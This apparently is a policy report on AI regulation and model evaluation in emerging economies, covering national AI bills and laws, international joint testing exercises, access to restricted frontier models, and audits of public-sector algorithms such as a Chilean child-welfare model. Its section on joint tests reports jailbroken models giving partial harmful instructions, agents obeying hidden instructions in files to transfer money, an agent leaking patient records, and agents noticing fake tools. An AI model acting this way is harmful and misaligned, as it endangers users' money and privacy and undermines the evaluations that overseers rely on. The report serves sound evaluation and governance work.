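Nigeria's House of Representatives gave four combined AI bills their second reading on 3 December 2024. One would set up a national institute for AI and robotic studies, while another, HB 942, would control how people use AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) found that HB 942 requires risk assessment but does not separate high-risk systems from low-risk ones. It also lacks the technical specifications companies would need to tell whether they complied. A regulator would have to write most of the detail afterwards.

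A separate 2025 Nigerian bill on the digital economy goes further on testing. A regulator would accredit AI auditors, and the minister would publish a yearly report on compliance. Schwab and colleagues count Nigeria's and Kenya's drafts among the most demanding for AI providers in the twenty jurisdictions they mapped. But no Nigerian AI bill had become law by 30 July 2026, when they finished collecting texts.

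Nigeria's existing regulators have acted against large technology companies without an AI law. In 2024 the competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million over its treatment of users and their data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. The case didn't concern an AI model, but it suggests that Nigeria's market of more than 200 million people gives its regulators some influence over foreign companies. Meta warned during the dispute that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, so a tougher order could have left Nigerians without those services.

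Chile's government introduced an AI bill in May 2024 that would require both providers and deployers to evaluate systems, but the bill has lost political support. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to advance in its present form. One described the government's revised text as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act, and said that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not backed the bill.

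Even if the Nigerian and Chilean bills passed, companies might keep their test results to themselves. Schwab and colleagues found that the risk-assessment provisions in both countries expressly do not require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority, while some provisions in Brazil and Kenya do. Without this requirement, a regulator has to suspect a problem before it knows what to ask for.

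Chile may get some protection sooner from its new data protection law, which was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. The law creates an agency that can fine companies for misusing personal data, including in automated decisions. Like Brazil's ANPD, the agency will handle only cases about personal data.

South Africa does not yet have an AI bill. The government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Schwab and colleagues found no South African law, guidance or strategy that dealt with general-purpose AI in any of the areas they examined. The country does have a data protection regulator and courts that can hear claims over automated decisions.

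### Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers classify their own systems before release and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology if the risk is medium or high.

High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the legal requirements. The prime minister decides which of them need a certificate from an approved organisation before anyone may use them. For the rest, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire an organisation to do it. Vietnam has therefore made testing compulsory without first founding a national testing institute, but the system will work only if there are enough competent certifiers.

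The law also covers foreign companies. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs a certificate, the provider must have a business presence or an authorised representative there. South Korea has a similar rule.

It is too early to judge how well Vietnam's approach works. Providers of systems already in use before March 2026 generally have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027. Until then, a hospital could lawfully keep using an old system without the new assessment, unless officials found a risk of serious harm and suspended it.

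In Kazakhstan, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed an AI law on 17 November 2025 that took effect in January 2026. It bans some uses, such as manipulating people without their awareness and scoring them on their social behaviour, and requires labels on AI-generated content. A system's owner is primarily responsible for managing its risks. The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, which Tokayev created two months before signing the law, leads policy and supervision.

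That ministry is also responsible for expanding the country's AI industry, and the law provides for a state platform on which to build AI products. The ministry could therefore end up supervising systems it helped develop. Vietnam's science ministry and India's technology ministry have similar conflicts.

Peru passed a law promoting AI in 2023 and approved its detailed regulations in September 2025. The regulations restrict high-risk uses and prohibit some others, but Schwab and colleagues found no provision in Peru on evaluating general-purpose AI. Officials can tell a company that a use is forbidden, but they will find it harder to show that a permitted chatbot is unsafe.

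### Why the routes differ

Politics seems to explain when these countries pass AI laws better than their need for regulation does. Vietnam has one ruling party, and its assembly passed the AI law within months of the ministry publishing a draft. Kazakhstan's parliament rarely resists the president. In Brazil, both houses of Congress have to agree, and in Kenya and Chile, opponents had a public forum where they could stop or slow a bill. The extra scrutiny may give the slower countries better laws, but their citizens wait longer for any protection.

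A country's choices also depend on its existing regulators. Brazil could write binding rules for courts and elections because powerful bodies already governed both, and its bill builds on an established data protection authority. Four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified likewise had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Kenya's bill would instead create a new office, which is more expensive, although the government had not yet budgeted for its AI strategy.

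European influence is easy to see in the texts. Kenya's bill, for example, has four risk classes, from "unacceptable" to "minimal", which match the ones commonly used to describe the EU's AI Act. Kenya's drafters also had an African model in the African Union's 2024 strategy, which sorts risks into harm to the environment, harm from faults in AI systems, harm to the structure of society, and harm to African values. But the strategy is non-binding, while the EU act contains duties and penalties that drafters could adapt.

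Trade with Europe is a weaker explanation. Brazil and Chile both trade more with China than with any other country, but neither has copied China's filing system. A Chilean company that sells AI in Europe must obey the European act whatever Chile's Congress decides. It might find matching rules convenient, but the companies that spoke at the hearings opposed them.

Okolo and Raji cite critics who warn that European rules may not suit countries with different social norms, economies and enforcement capacity. Enforcement capacity is the most practical problem, because a regulator without enough staff might enforce the rules only against the companies it happened to hear about.

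Countries that want a local AI industry have made different choices about regulation. Kenya's committee treated small developers as a reason to hold back. Kazakhstan and Vietnam also want to develop an industry, but their governments passed laws, partly to give companies clear rules. A local industry is therefore more likely to affect how heavy the duties are and how long companies get to comply than whether a country regulates.

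### How the countries compare

The table covers AI-specific rules in force in early December 2026. General laws, such as those on data protection, apply in every country listed.

| Country | AI-specific law in force | Who tests | Who can act on a test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Rules for courts, elections and some crimes; general bill pending | No national institute; auditors check courts' impact assessments | The judicial council and electoral court in their fields; the data protection authority and sector regulators under general law |
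| Kenya | None; a committee wants to shelve the bill | An institute in the international network, with no statute | The data protection commissioner and sector regulators, under general law |
| Nigeria | None found by July 2026; bills pending | No national institute | The data protection and consumer protection commissions, under general law |
| Chile | None; bill stalled | No national institute | Existing regulators, and the new data protection agency |
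| South Africa | None; draft policy withdrawn | No national institute | The data protection regulator and courts, under general law |
| Vietnam | General AI law | Providers and approved certifiers | The science ministry and other authorities |
| Kazakhstan | General AI law | Mainly the owners of systems | The AI ministry and other authorities |
| Peru | General AI law and regulations | No national institute | Existing authorities |
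| *India* | Labelling rules for online platforms | An institute announced but not formally constituted by October | The technology ministry and sector regulators |
| *European Union* | AI Act | Developers, and the AI Office | The Commission, through the AI Office; national authorities for most products |
| *United Kingdom* | No general AI law | The AI Security Institute | Sector regulators, under general law |
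| *United States* | No general federal law; state laws such as California's | A federal institute, by agreement with developers | State attorneys general and federal regulators |
| *China* | Rules for generative AI, and other AI rules | Companies, with checks by the regulator | The internet regulator |

Emerging economies do not differ clearly from larger and richer states in their legal power over AI. Vietnam has a general AI law, which Britain lacks. In Schwab and colleagues' mapping, eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the European Union's can act on its own findings. Only six of the mapping's 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI are in binding law. One is the Brazilian rule on auditing the courts' systems, while Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom have none of the six.

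Some emerging economies have proposed more ambitious AI rules than some richer ones. Outside the EU and South Korea, the only texts in the mapping that make risk assessment mandatory are bills from Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria. If all four had passed, those countries would have had stricter duties for AI providers than Britain or Japan.

The larger difference is who can produce a reliable test result. Britain, the United States and China have testers with money and staff, and the latter two also have most of the leading developers within reach. The mapping, which leaves out China, lists an evaluation body in only one emerging economy, India, and that body had still not been formally set up in October. A regulator in Kenya or Chile that suspects a fault in a foreign model may have the power to question the local company using it, but it has no well-funded national institute to ask for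 a test.

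## Can an emerging economy test frontier models itself, or must it share the work?

An emerging economy can test open-weight models on its own, as well as closed models that anyone can pay to use, and the computing may cost little. Restricted frontier models are harder to test because, in 2026, an institute needed the developer's consent to test one before release, and the developer sometimes needed the US government's consent. Joint tests give a small institute tools and colleagues. But Kenya, the only emerging economy in the international network, has taken part in two joint tests without any documented role in running the models.

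### What a test needs

To evaluate a frontier model, an institute needs computing power, test data, scoring tools, staff, steady funding and access to the model. Few institutes control all six.

The developer of a closed model controls access. Most outside testers get a programming interface, through which they send prompts and read the answers. This is enough to learn whether a model gives bad medical advice in Hausa, but not to study its internal workings, and the developer can close the account. Sienka Dounia, an African researcher in AI safety, describes meeting scepticism when asking for access, in Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*

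Unless an institute owns chips, cloud companies control most of the computing power it can use, and the cost depends on the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a November 2026 study by Sumaya Nur Adan of the University of Oxford and six colleagues, records how much computing power several African projects used. Sunbird AI in Uganda needed about 20 hours on high-end chips for a study of speech recognition, which would cost about $60 at a rental price of $3 an hour. A Barcelona team that tested ultrasound software on scans from five African countries used one ordinary graphics card.

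Neither project tested a frontier model. Tests of AI agents cost more, because an agent may take many steps on each task and the institute pays for the text at every step. Prices are usually in dollars. Models also often split text in languages with little training data into more tokens, so the same question can cost more in Telugu than in English.

A country has the most control over test data, since its own people can write questions about local fraud or medicine and run them with free software such as Inspect or Moonshot.

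Scoring is harder, because testers often use another language model, called a judge, to mark the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls automated marking a practical foundation for outside evaluations, because it can handle many answers and treat different models consistently. It also warns of limits, and some of the worst concern languages spoken in emerging economies.

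A government can hire its own staff if it can compete with company salaries. By the study's estimate, fourteen of the credited authors on the network's latest joint test came from Australia, twelve from Singapore and four from Kenya.

Funding is often short-term. IrokoBench, a benchmark for 17 African languages, relied on five grants and credit schemes. None of the access programmes that the African projects used renews automatically, and the commercial ones do not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. Uhura, a benchmark from the African research community Masakhane, used free credits from OpenAI, whose models it tested, and several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published independently, but a national institute with the same arrangement would struggle to convince a sceptical public that it would risk upsetting its supplier.

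### What the joint tests found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint testing exercises. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot using Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the pilot aimed to compare methods, so the testers chose well-known public benchmarks that strong models had nearly mastered.

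Even so, their results differed. On a set of school maths problems, the model scored 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 in the British and 89.9 in Singapore's. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number from the text in different ways. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2. A regulator using Singapore's result and a pass mark of 90 percent would have failed the model before the correction and passed it afterwards.

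Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, largely because the American team had put more work into its prompts. That team also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Swahili and Yoruba, though the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

In early 2025 the members tested whether safeguards hold up across languages. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, while other members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and marked the answers (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Human markers accepted an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's.

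The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model handled only about half the attempts acceptably. In Kiswahili and several other languages, a model sometimes opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. The judge often accepted these answers because of the warning.

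The judge disagreed with the human markers most often in Japanese (18.9 percent of answers) and Telugu (15 percent). In four languages, including Kiswahili, the disagreement rate was 5 percent or less. On this evidence, a Kenyan institute could have trusted automated marking more than a Japanese institute could.

The next exercise, in July 2025, reversed that picture. It covered AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a payment system. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but sent the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, for example to transfer the user's money to a stranger. Others were easy to do carelessly, such as posting a batch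 of tweets when one contained a password.

The larger model passed about 46 percent of the tasks and the smaller one 23 percent. These rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or made errors carrying it out. In English, about 30 percent of attempts at harmless tasks failed because of execution errors. Each result also comes from a single run, and some agents detected that the tools were fake.

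Even so, in the Kiswahili tests, the larger model complied when asked to share patient records for "research purposes", without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed. A Kenyan hospital would want to know this before giving such an agent access to its files.

The exercise's two judges disagreed with human markers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of task. In Kiswahili it averaged about 40 percent. Human markers passed only about 35 percent of the agents' attempts in that language, so a judge that failed every attempt would have done about as well.

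The two exercises used different models, judges and risks, so the comparison is rough. But a judge that can mark a chatbot's answers in Kiswahili may not be able to follow an agent through a series of actions. The judges were usually too lenient, for example passing an agent that had begun a criminal task and then paused to ask a question.

Automated marking is meant to make large tests practical, but it saves the least work in languages where trained human markers may be hardest to find. The agent test produced 312 records in each language. At ten minutes a record, one person would need a manageable 52 hours per language, but a test ten times larger would take 520. Seah and colleagues include Kenya's recommendation to train more Kiswahili-speaking markers and adapt the automated judges to the language. India could have supplied markers for Hindi and Telugu, but it was not a member.

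### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Adan and colleagues developed a framework to measure how much control evaluators have over their own work. Its four dimensions are power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power includes design authority (deciding what to test and how to score it) and infrastructure authority (controlling computing, data, funding and access to models). The access dimension covers the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources, such as for how long. A test is adequate if it is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform. An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to test, publish the results and repeat the work without anyone else's approval.

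The researchers searched for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025, examined 47 sources closely and kept twelve projects. Three of the researchers coded each project separately and resolved disagreements by discussion.

| Project | Subject | Design | Infrastructure | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint test | Safeguards in ten languages | External | External | None |
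| Agent joint test | Fraud and data leaks | Shared | External | Minimal |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | Fifteen kinds of task in 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Reasoning, maths and knowledge in 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
| InkubaLM | A small model for five languages | African | Shared | Partial |
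| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment of tweets in five languages | African | African | High |
| Georgia Tech and Google | Cultural bias in medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
| University of Barcelona | Ultrasound software in five countries | External | External | Not assessed |
| Qhala | Critique of a medical benchmark | African | None used | Critique only |
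| Rwanda review | AI in higher education | African | None used | Analysis only |

Projects that controlled only the design of their tests achieved partial independence at most. Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench decided what to test but depended on computing and model access that others could withdraw. Only Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti, which controlled both design and infrastructure, achieved high independence.

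This result follows partly from the definitions, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because they count the ability to rerun a test as part of independence. It also depends on how they classified funding. They coded a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control, since the funder cannot withdraw it at will, but free cloud credits as only partly under its control. Sunbird AI's computing came from an American foundation. If a foreign grant also counts as dependence, SAfriSenti is the only project left in the top category.

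SAfriSenti and Sunbird AI also had an easier job than a safety institute would, because they worked with models they could run on university or rented machines. Uhura tested GPT-4o and Claude, which the team could not have controlled however much hardware it had. The table is therefore better evidence that African teams can design and run good evaluations than that they can evaluate closed frontier models independently.

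The researchers coded each member institute's role in each joint testing exercise. This produced 29 records, with ten from the pilot, ten from the multilingual exercise and nine from the agent exercise, in which the United States did not take part. Seven of the pilot records are nearly empty because the report on the pilot names only the three institutes that led it.

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the main tests. Kenya's role grew between the exercises. Its team marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise. In the agent exercise, it also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own method, and no document shows Kenya running a model.

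Canada, a rich country with many AI researchers, had a similar role. It translated and marked Cantonese and Farsi and wrote the analyses, but there is no record of it running models in any exercise. Lack of money therefore cannot fully explain this role. Canada and Kenya may both have chosen to specialise in languages. The EU's AI Office had nearly the opposite role in the agent exercise. It was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but there is no record of it helping to design them.

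The study relies on public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, so a member may have run a model without the documents mentioning it. The twelve projects are not a representative sample, and two of the joint tests appear in both sets of data because Kenya took part in them. The researchers plan interviews, which could establish whether Kenya asked to run models and was turned down, or never wanted to run them.

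The difference matters for a government deciding what to pay for. If Kenya lacked computing power, a grant or a few rented chips might be enough. If the leaders preferred to keep the tests on their own platforms, Kenya would have to negotiate a different role. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no record of dedicated computing power.

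### Which governments could test the restricted models

The joint tests mostly used models that were already public, but the most worrying systems of 2026 were not public. In April, for example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to a limited group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing.

The British institute tested Mythos and published its assessment that month. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked with Anthropic about how the model worked but could not test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* reported that in May still no EU government or company seemed to have hands-on access, so wealth and a large market were evidently not enough to secure it.

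Anthropic expanded the programme in June to organisations in fifteen more countries. It did not publish the list, but Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India, adds 15 other countries* (2026) lists fourteen names from the Financial Times. India is the only emerging economy among them. The new recipients also included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

This access let partners use the model to find holes in their own systems before attackers did. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that many of the new partners worked in fields such as power, water and health care, or maintained software that other organisations rely on. Neither report names the Indian recipients or mentions an Indian government body. India's planned institute was still recruiting its first director that month, so it could hardly have tested the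 model even if Anthropic had offered it.

Less than two weeks later, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that users could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic responded by disabling access worldwide, according to Prokerala's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). After another two weeks, the government let the company supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American firms, as the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported. A foreign institute testing either model would have lost access through no fault of its own.

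ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in September, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so Britain still had more access than almost anyone outside the United States.

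None of these reports mentions an emerging economy's government testing a restricted frontier model. Some of the reasons are commercial. Leicht's *Cut Off* argues that serving one more country is expensive for a developer, because the newest models need a great deal of computing power and each new market brings compliance costs. The argument applies less to testing, since an institute running a few thousand prompts uses far less computing power than a country's banks. But the developer's staff would still have to vet the testers, agree on security measures and answer questions, and a small market offers little in return.

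National security is a harder obstacle because an institute cannot overcome it with money. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the rules on access as fragmented. AI companies decide case by case who gets access, while governments try to regain some control. An institute in Nairobi or Brasília has no published criteria it can meet to qualify for access.

Countries outside the tests also lose time to prepare. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that a government that learns of a dangerous capability only after release has to deal with the effects when better-connected states have already patched their systems. But a government doesn't necessarily need to run the test itself to get a warning. Brazil's central bank could protect its payment system with a timely list of flaws from Britain or Anthropic,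 if someone had agreed to send it. Such an agreement would probably be easier to get than access to the model.

### What open-weight models allow

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an institute can download them and test the model on its own machines. Nobody can cut off the institute's access or change the model partway through, and the institute can repeat the test on the same version a year later. It can also study the model's internal workings, or retrain it to see how easily a criminal could remove the safeguards. The maker of a closed model would rarely permit either.

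The hardware an institute needs depends on the size of the model. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so an institute would need at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on one chip. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the memory needed, but the pilot's testers listed this kind of compression among the choices that can change a result.

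Kenya's institute could therefore repeat much of the multilingual test without permission. Both models are open-weight, Singapore's software is free, and Vij and colleagues put the prompts in a public repository. They do not name the judge, so Kenya would have to choose its own or use human markers. This modest exercise would give Kenya a documented model run and let it change the questions, test for other harms and decide when to publish. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the exercise. That is true of Singapore's platform, but it matters less when the test materials are public.

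Test results from an open-weight model do not apply to a closed one. They may not even apply to a local product based on the same model, because the seller may have added filters or retrained it. Open weights also become available too late for test findings to delay the model's launch, though a regulator could still warn hospitals not to use it.

Another weakness is that the supply of open models could shrink. Brookings points out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral both moved away from their early openness. A developer cannot take back downloaded copies, but it can keep its next model closed. An institute that tests only open models would then know less each year about the models its country's citizens use. To avoid this, it also needs a budget for testing closed models on sale to the public.

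### Sharing the work through a regional body

A regional body could spread these costs over many countries. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposed an African AI Safety Institute, benchmarks in more than 25 African languages and a yearly forum at the African Union. It also reported that only 26.8 percent of the states measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

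The proposal also stated that no African country had a dedicated institute, although Kenya had joined the international network the year before. Stephanie Kasaon of the AI Action Lab, who co-wrote the proposal, is also listed among Kenya's contributors to both later joint tests. This fits the view that Kenya's institute is a working group that draws on outside organisations.

The African institute still appears to be a proposal. It has no announced funder and has not run a test. Adan and one of her co-authors on the 2026 study, Joanna Wiaterek, also helped write the proposal, so they already favoured an African institute when they called for long-term funding of African institutions. Their evidence on short-term credits still supports that call, because a team that must reapply every year cannot plan to test each new model.

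Southeast Asian governments backed a regional AI safety network in 2025, when Malaysia chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It is unclear who pays for its work or whether it has tested a model. Singapore gives the region one clear advantage over Africa because it already has the staff, the software and the experience of running tests for other countries. The multilingual exercise included Malay but not Vietnamese, Thai or Indonesian. Vietnam's new law depends on competent certifiers, who could use shared tests in Vietnamese straight away.

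The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, is a group of research organisations without government powers. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and International Innovation Corps. The Global Center employs several of the people who wrote the African proposal.

The network announced five projects for its first year: benchmarks in several languages, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for public procurement, new evaluation methods, and a study of whether AI health tools help doctors. Digital Watch mentions no completed tests at the launch and names no main funder. Microsoft promised to invest in infrastructure and shared data. This may help, but Microsoft also sells AI to hospitals and ministries, so the network should be able to publish bad results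 about Microsoft's products without losing access to that infrastructure.

The network may also benefit from the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, announced the same week, in which leading developers agreed to share data on how people use their models and to work on multilingual benchmarks. Testers could use the data to learn which questions people in Lagos or Lucknow ask. The commitments did not include access to unreleased models.

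At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras said that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa, China and the United Nations, and asked them to coordinate. A small country may have only a few people who can evaluate a model. If they also have to represent it at every network's meetings, they will have little time left for testing.

Countries can most easily share software, computing contracts, security procedures and the engineers who keep a test running, because these cost about the same for two countries as for twenty. Markers and legal knowledge have to be local. In the multilingual exercise, Canada's team found that a question about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A regional institute that wrote all its questions in one capital would make many mistakes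 of this kind.

Sharing the work would reduce costs more than it would improve access to restricted models. A developer has more reason to deal with a body that represents 30 countries than with each one separately. But even the EU's cybersecurity agency seems to have waited until June for access to Mythos, and the American order that month applied to foreigners regardless of bloc.

A shared body can also repeat the division of work in which Kenya wrote tasks and Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues suggest conditions to prevent this. Each participant would lead the testing for at least one kind of harm, including the scoring, and would have direct access to the models and computing under a written agreement lasting several years. The body would check its automated judges in every language, and members could publish separately and keep using the data they helped create.

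These conditions would make joint tests slower and more expensive. The pilot also showed that teams running the same test separately can get different answers, but that disagreement led Singapore's team to find the faults in its own score. In an African institute, Nigeria could run the Yoruba tests and Kenya the Kiswahili ones, and each could repeat a sample of the other's work.

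## Would an institute reach the AI systems already in use?

An institute that tests models in a laboratory would probably have missed the faults in two of Latin America's best-documented public AI systems, neither of which used a frontier model. One system ranked children by their risk of harm, and auditors found its faults because a ministry let them see its data. The other searched the streets of Buenos Aires for fugitives, and a court case gave experts the access they needed to find its faults.

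Critics of AI safety institutes use cases like these to make a general objection, that an institute copied from the British one might never look at the AI systems already in use in emerging economies. The British institute is best known for testing whether advanced models could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network, while the systems already in use affect who gets a welfare payment, a hospital bed, a loan or a visit from the police. Galdon Clavell and Magaard made this objection in detail, with figures, in July 2026.

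### How many systems has anyone audited?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard start from a 2024 inventory by Sebastián Smart and know of no similar one for any other developing region. Smart's inventory lists 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, mostly in welfare, health, education, justice and policing. For most of them, outsiders can't find out which office runs the system, whether it is still in use or how well it works. Chile's transparency council also found gaps in the public information about automated systems that affect access to benefits and public services, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026).

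The two researchers count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments, compared with the 234 algorithms. Their count covers ten years and spans Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no fully published audit of a system in use in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The table shows the main cases they describe, except the academic tests of commercial face and speech services in India.

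| System | Who examined it | Access | What happened to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Laura, a warning system in Brazilian hospitals | Eticas, for the Inter-American Development Bank | Hospital records and interviews | Published in 2021 |
| A national child-welfare model | Eticas, for a ministry | Data, under a confidentiality agreement | Unpublished until the 2026 summary |
| A national job-matching system in Latin America | Eticas | Full records for 2018 to 2020 | Report unpublished |
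| A predictor of teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina | A University of Buenos Aires laboratory | The published method only | Published |
| Face recognition in Buenos Aires | Experts in a court case | Through the court | Used in the judgment |
| Colombia's Sisbén IV welfare classification | Fundación Karisma | Documents only | Published |
| Aadhaar-based wage payments in India | LibTech India | Tens of millions of transactions | Published |
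| Samagra Vedika, a welfare system in Telangana, India | Amnesty International | Refused | Method and human rights findings published |

The total is hard to reproduce because it depends on which assessments are counted. GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, has assessed more than a dozen public systems, and Eticas has assessed thirteen in Africa, Asia and the Pacific with the German development agency GIZ. Including all of these brings the total above twenty. Excluding them, along with the unpublished reports and the Indian tests of commercial services, leaves only a handful. The comparison with 234 algorithms is also rough, since some of those may no longer be in use. But even if forty had been assessed, most of the systems would remain unexamined, and none of the cases above concerns a bank's loan model.

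An audit can reveal faults in software that hospitals already use, as it did with Robot Laura, which warns staff when a patient is getting worse. By 2021 the software had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. Eticas examined 2,874 records from one hospital and found that, among patients aged 18 to 39, 68 percent of the alarms for men were correct, compared with only 39 percent for women. The software also missed younger women in danger more often than the audit's fairness limits allowed. The groups may have been small, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a hospital could act on the finding immediately by telling its nurses not to rely on the software for younger women.

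### The model that ranked children

Between 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a child-welfare model for a Latin American ministry, built on data from 3.9 million children and 280 variables. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not name the country for confidentiality reasons, but it was almost certainly Chile. *AI and Inclusion*, a study by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, describes a Chilean "Child Alert System" built on the same number of children and variables. Officials told the group that Eticas was auditing the system with money from the Inter-American Development Bank.

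Researchers from Adolfo Ibáñez University in Chile and Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand built the model, using data on 3.9 million children to train and test it. The ministry used the scores in twelve pilot municipalities, where local offices received a ranked list and offered families help that they could refuse. The model was a LASSO regression, a statistical method from 1996 that keeps the most useful variables and drops the rest, so an institute looking for dangerous capabilities would have had no reason to examine it.

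One fault was in what the model predicted. The ministry wanted to find children whose rights were at risk, but no government register records that directly. The developers tried five substitutes and favoured the separation of a child from the family, because the model predicted it best. But many children suffer serious harm without the state removing them from home, and the model could not learn from those cases.

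The headline figure for accuracy also misled people. The developers reported a score of 0.94, which means that if you pick one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model ranks the first higher 94 percent of the time. But the system suggested alerts only for the top 5 percent of children, and at that cut-off it caught 73 percent of those later separated. About 3 in every 1,000 children are separated, so among 100,000 children the model would flag 5,000, including 219 of the 300 who would be separated. More than 95 percent of the children it flagged would not be separated. A caseworker who has heard "94 percent" will expect a much more accurate list, though this one may still be a sensible way to decide whom to offer voluntary help.

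The auditors' best-known finding is that the model worked as a poverty detector, because scores rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell. Eticas had publicly predicted this when the government announced the system. Derechos Digitales reports that the developers' own 2019 study also found the model more sensitive for children from poorer families, who use more public services and so leave more records.

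Calling the model a "poverty detector" simplifies a little, because much of what it detected was a family's earlier contact with the state, which is more common among the poor. A child with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk score. In the developers' tests, the model caught 69 percent of later separations among children under four when it had the agency's records, and 40 percent without them.

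The audit did find things that the ministry could not have learned from the developers' results. Indigenous children got higher scores than others even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. Foreign children got lower scores than citizens, probably because many had no national identity number and the databases held little about them. The auditors also criticised the model for scoring 16- and 17-year-olds although its training data contained none. The ministry could already have learned this from the developers' report, in which the developers recommended using the model anyway, assuming that this group would resemble 14- and 15-year-olds.

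Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned it never published it, and the auditors don't know whether the ministry adopted any of their recommendations. Derechos Digitales used Chile's transparency law to obtain the developers' final report, but officials refused to provide figures on how the tool performed in use or a breakdown of the flagged children by sex, income or migrant status. By November 2020 the tool had identified 57 percent of the children whom the local offices were helping, and local staff and a public early-childhood programme had identified the rest.

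### Face recognition in Buenos Aires

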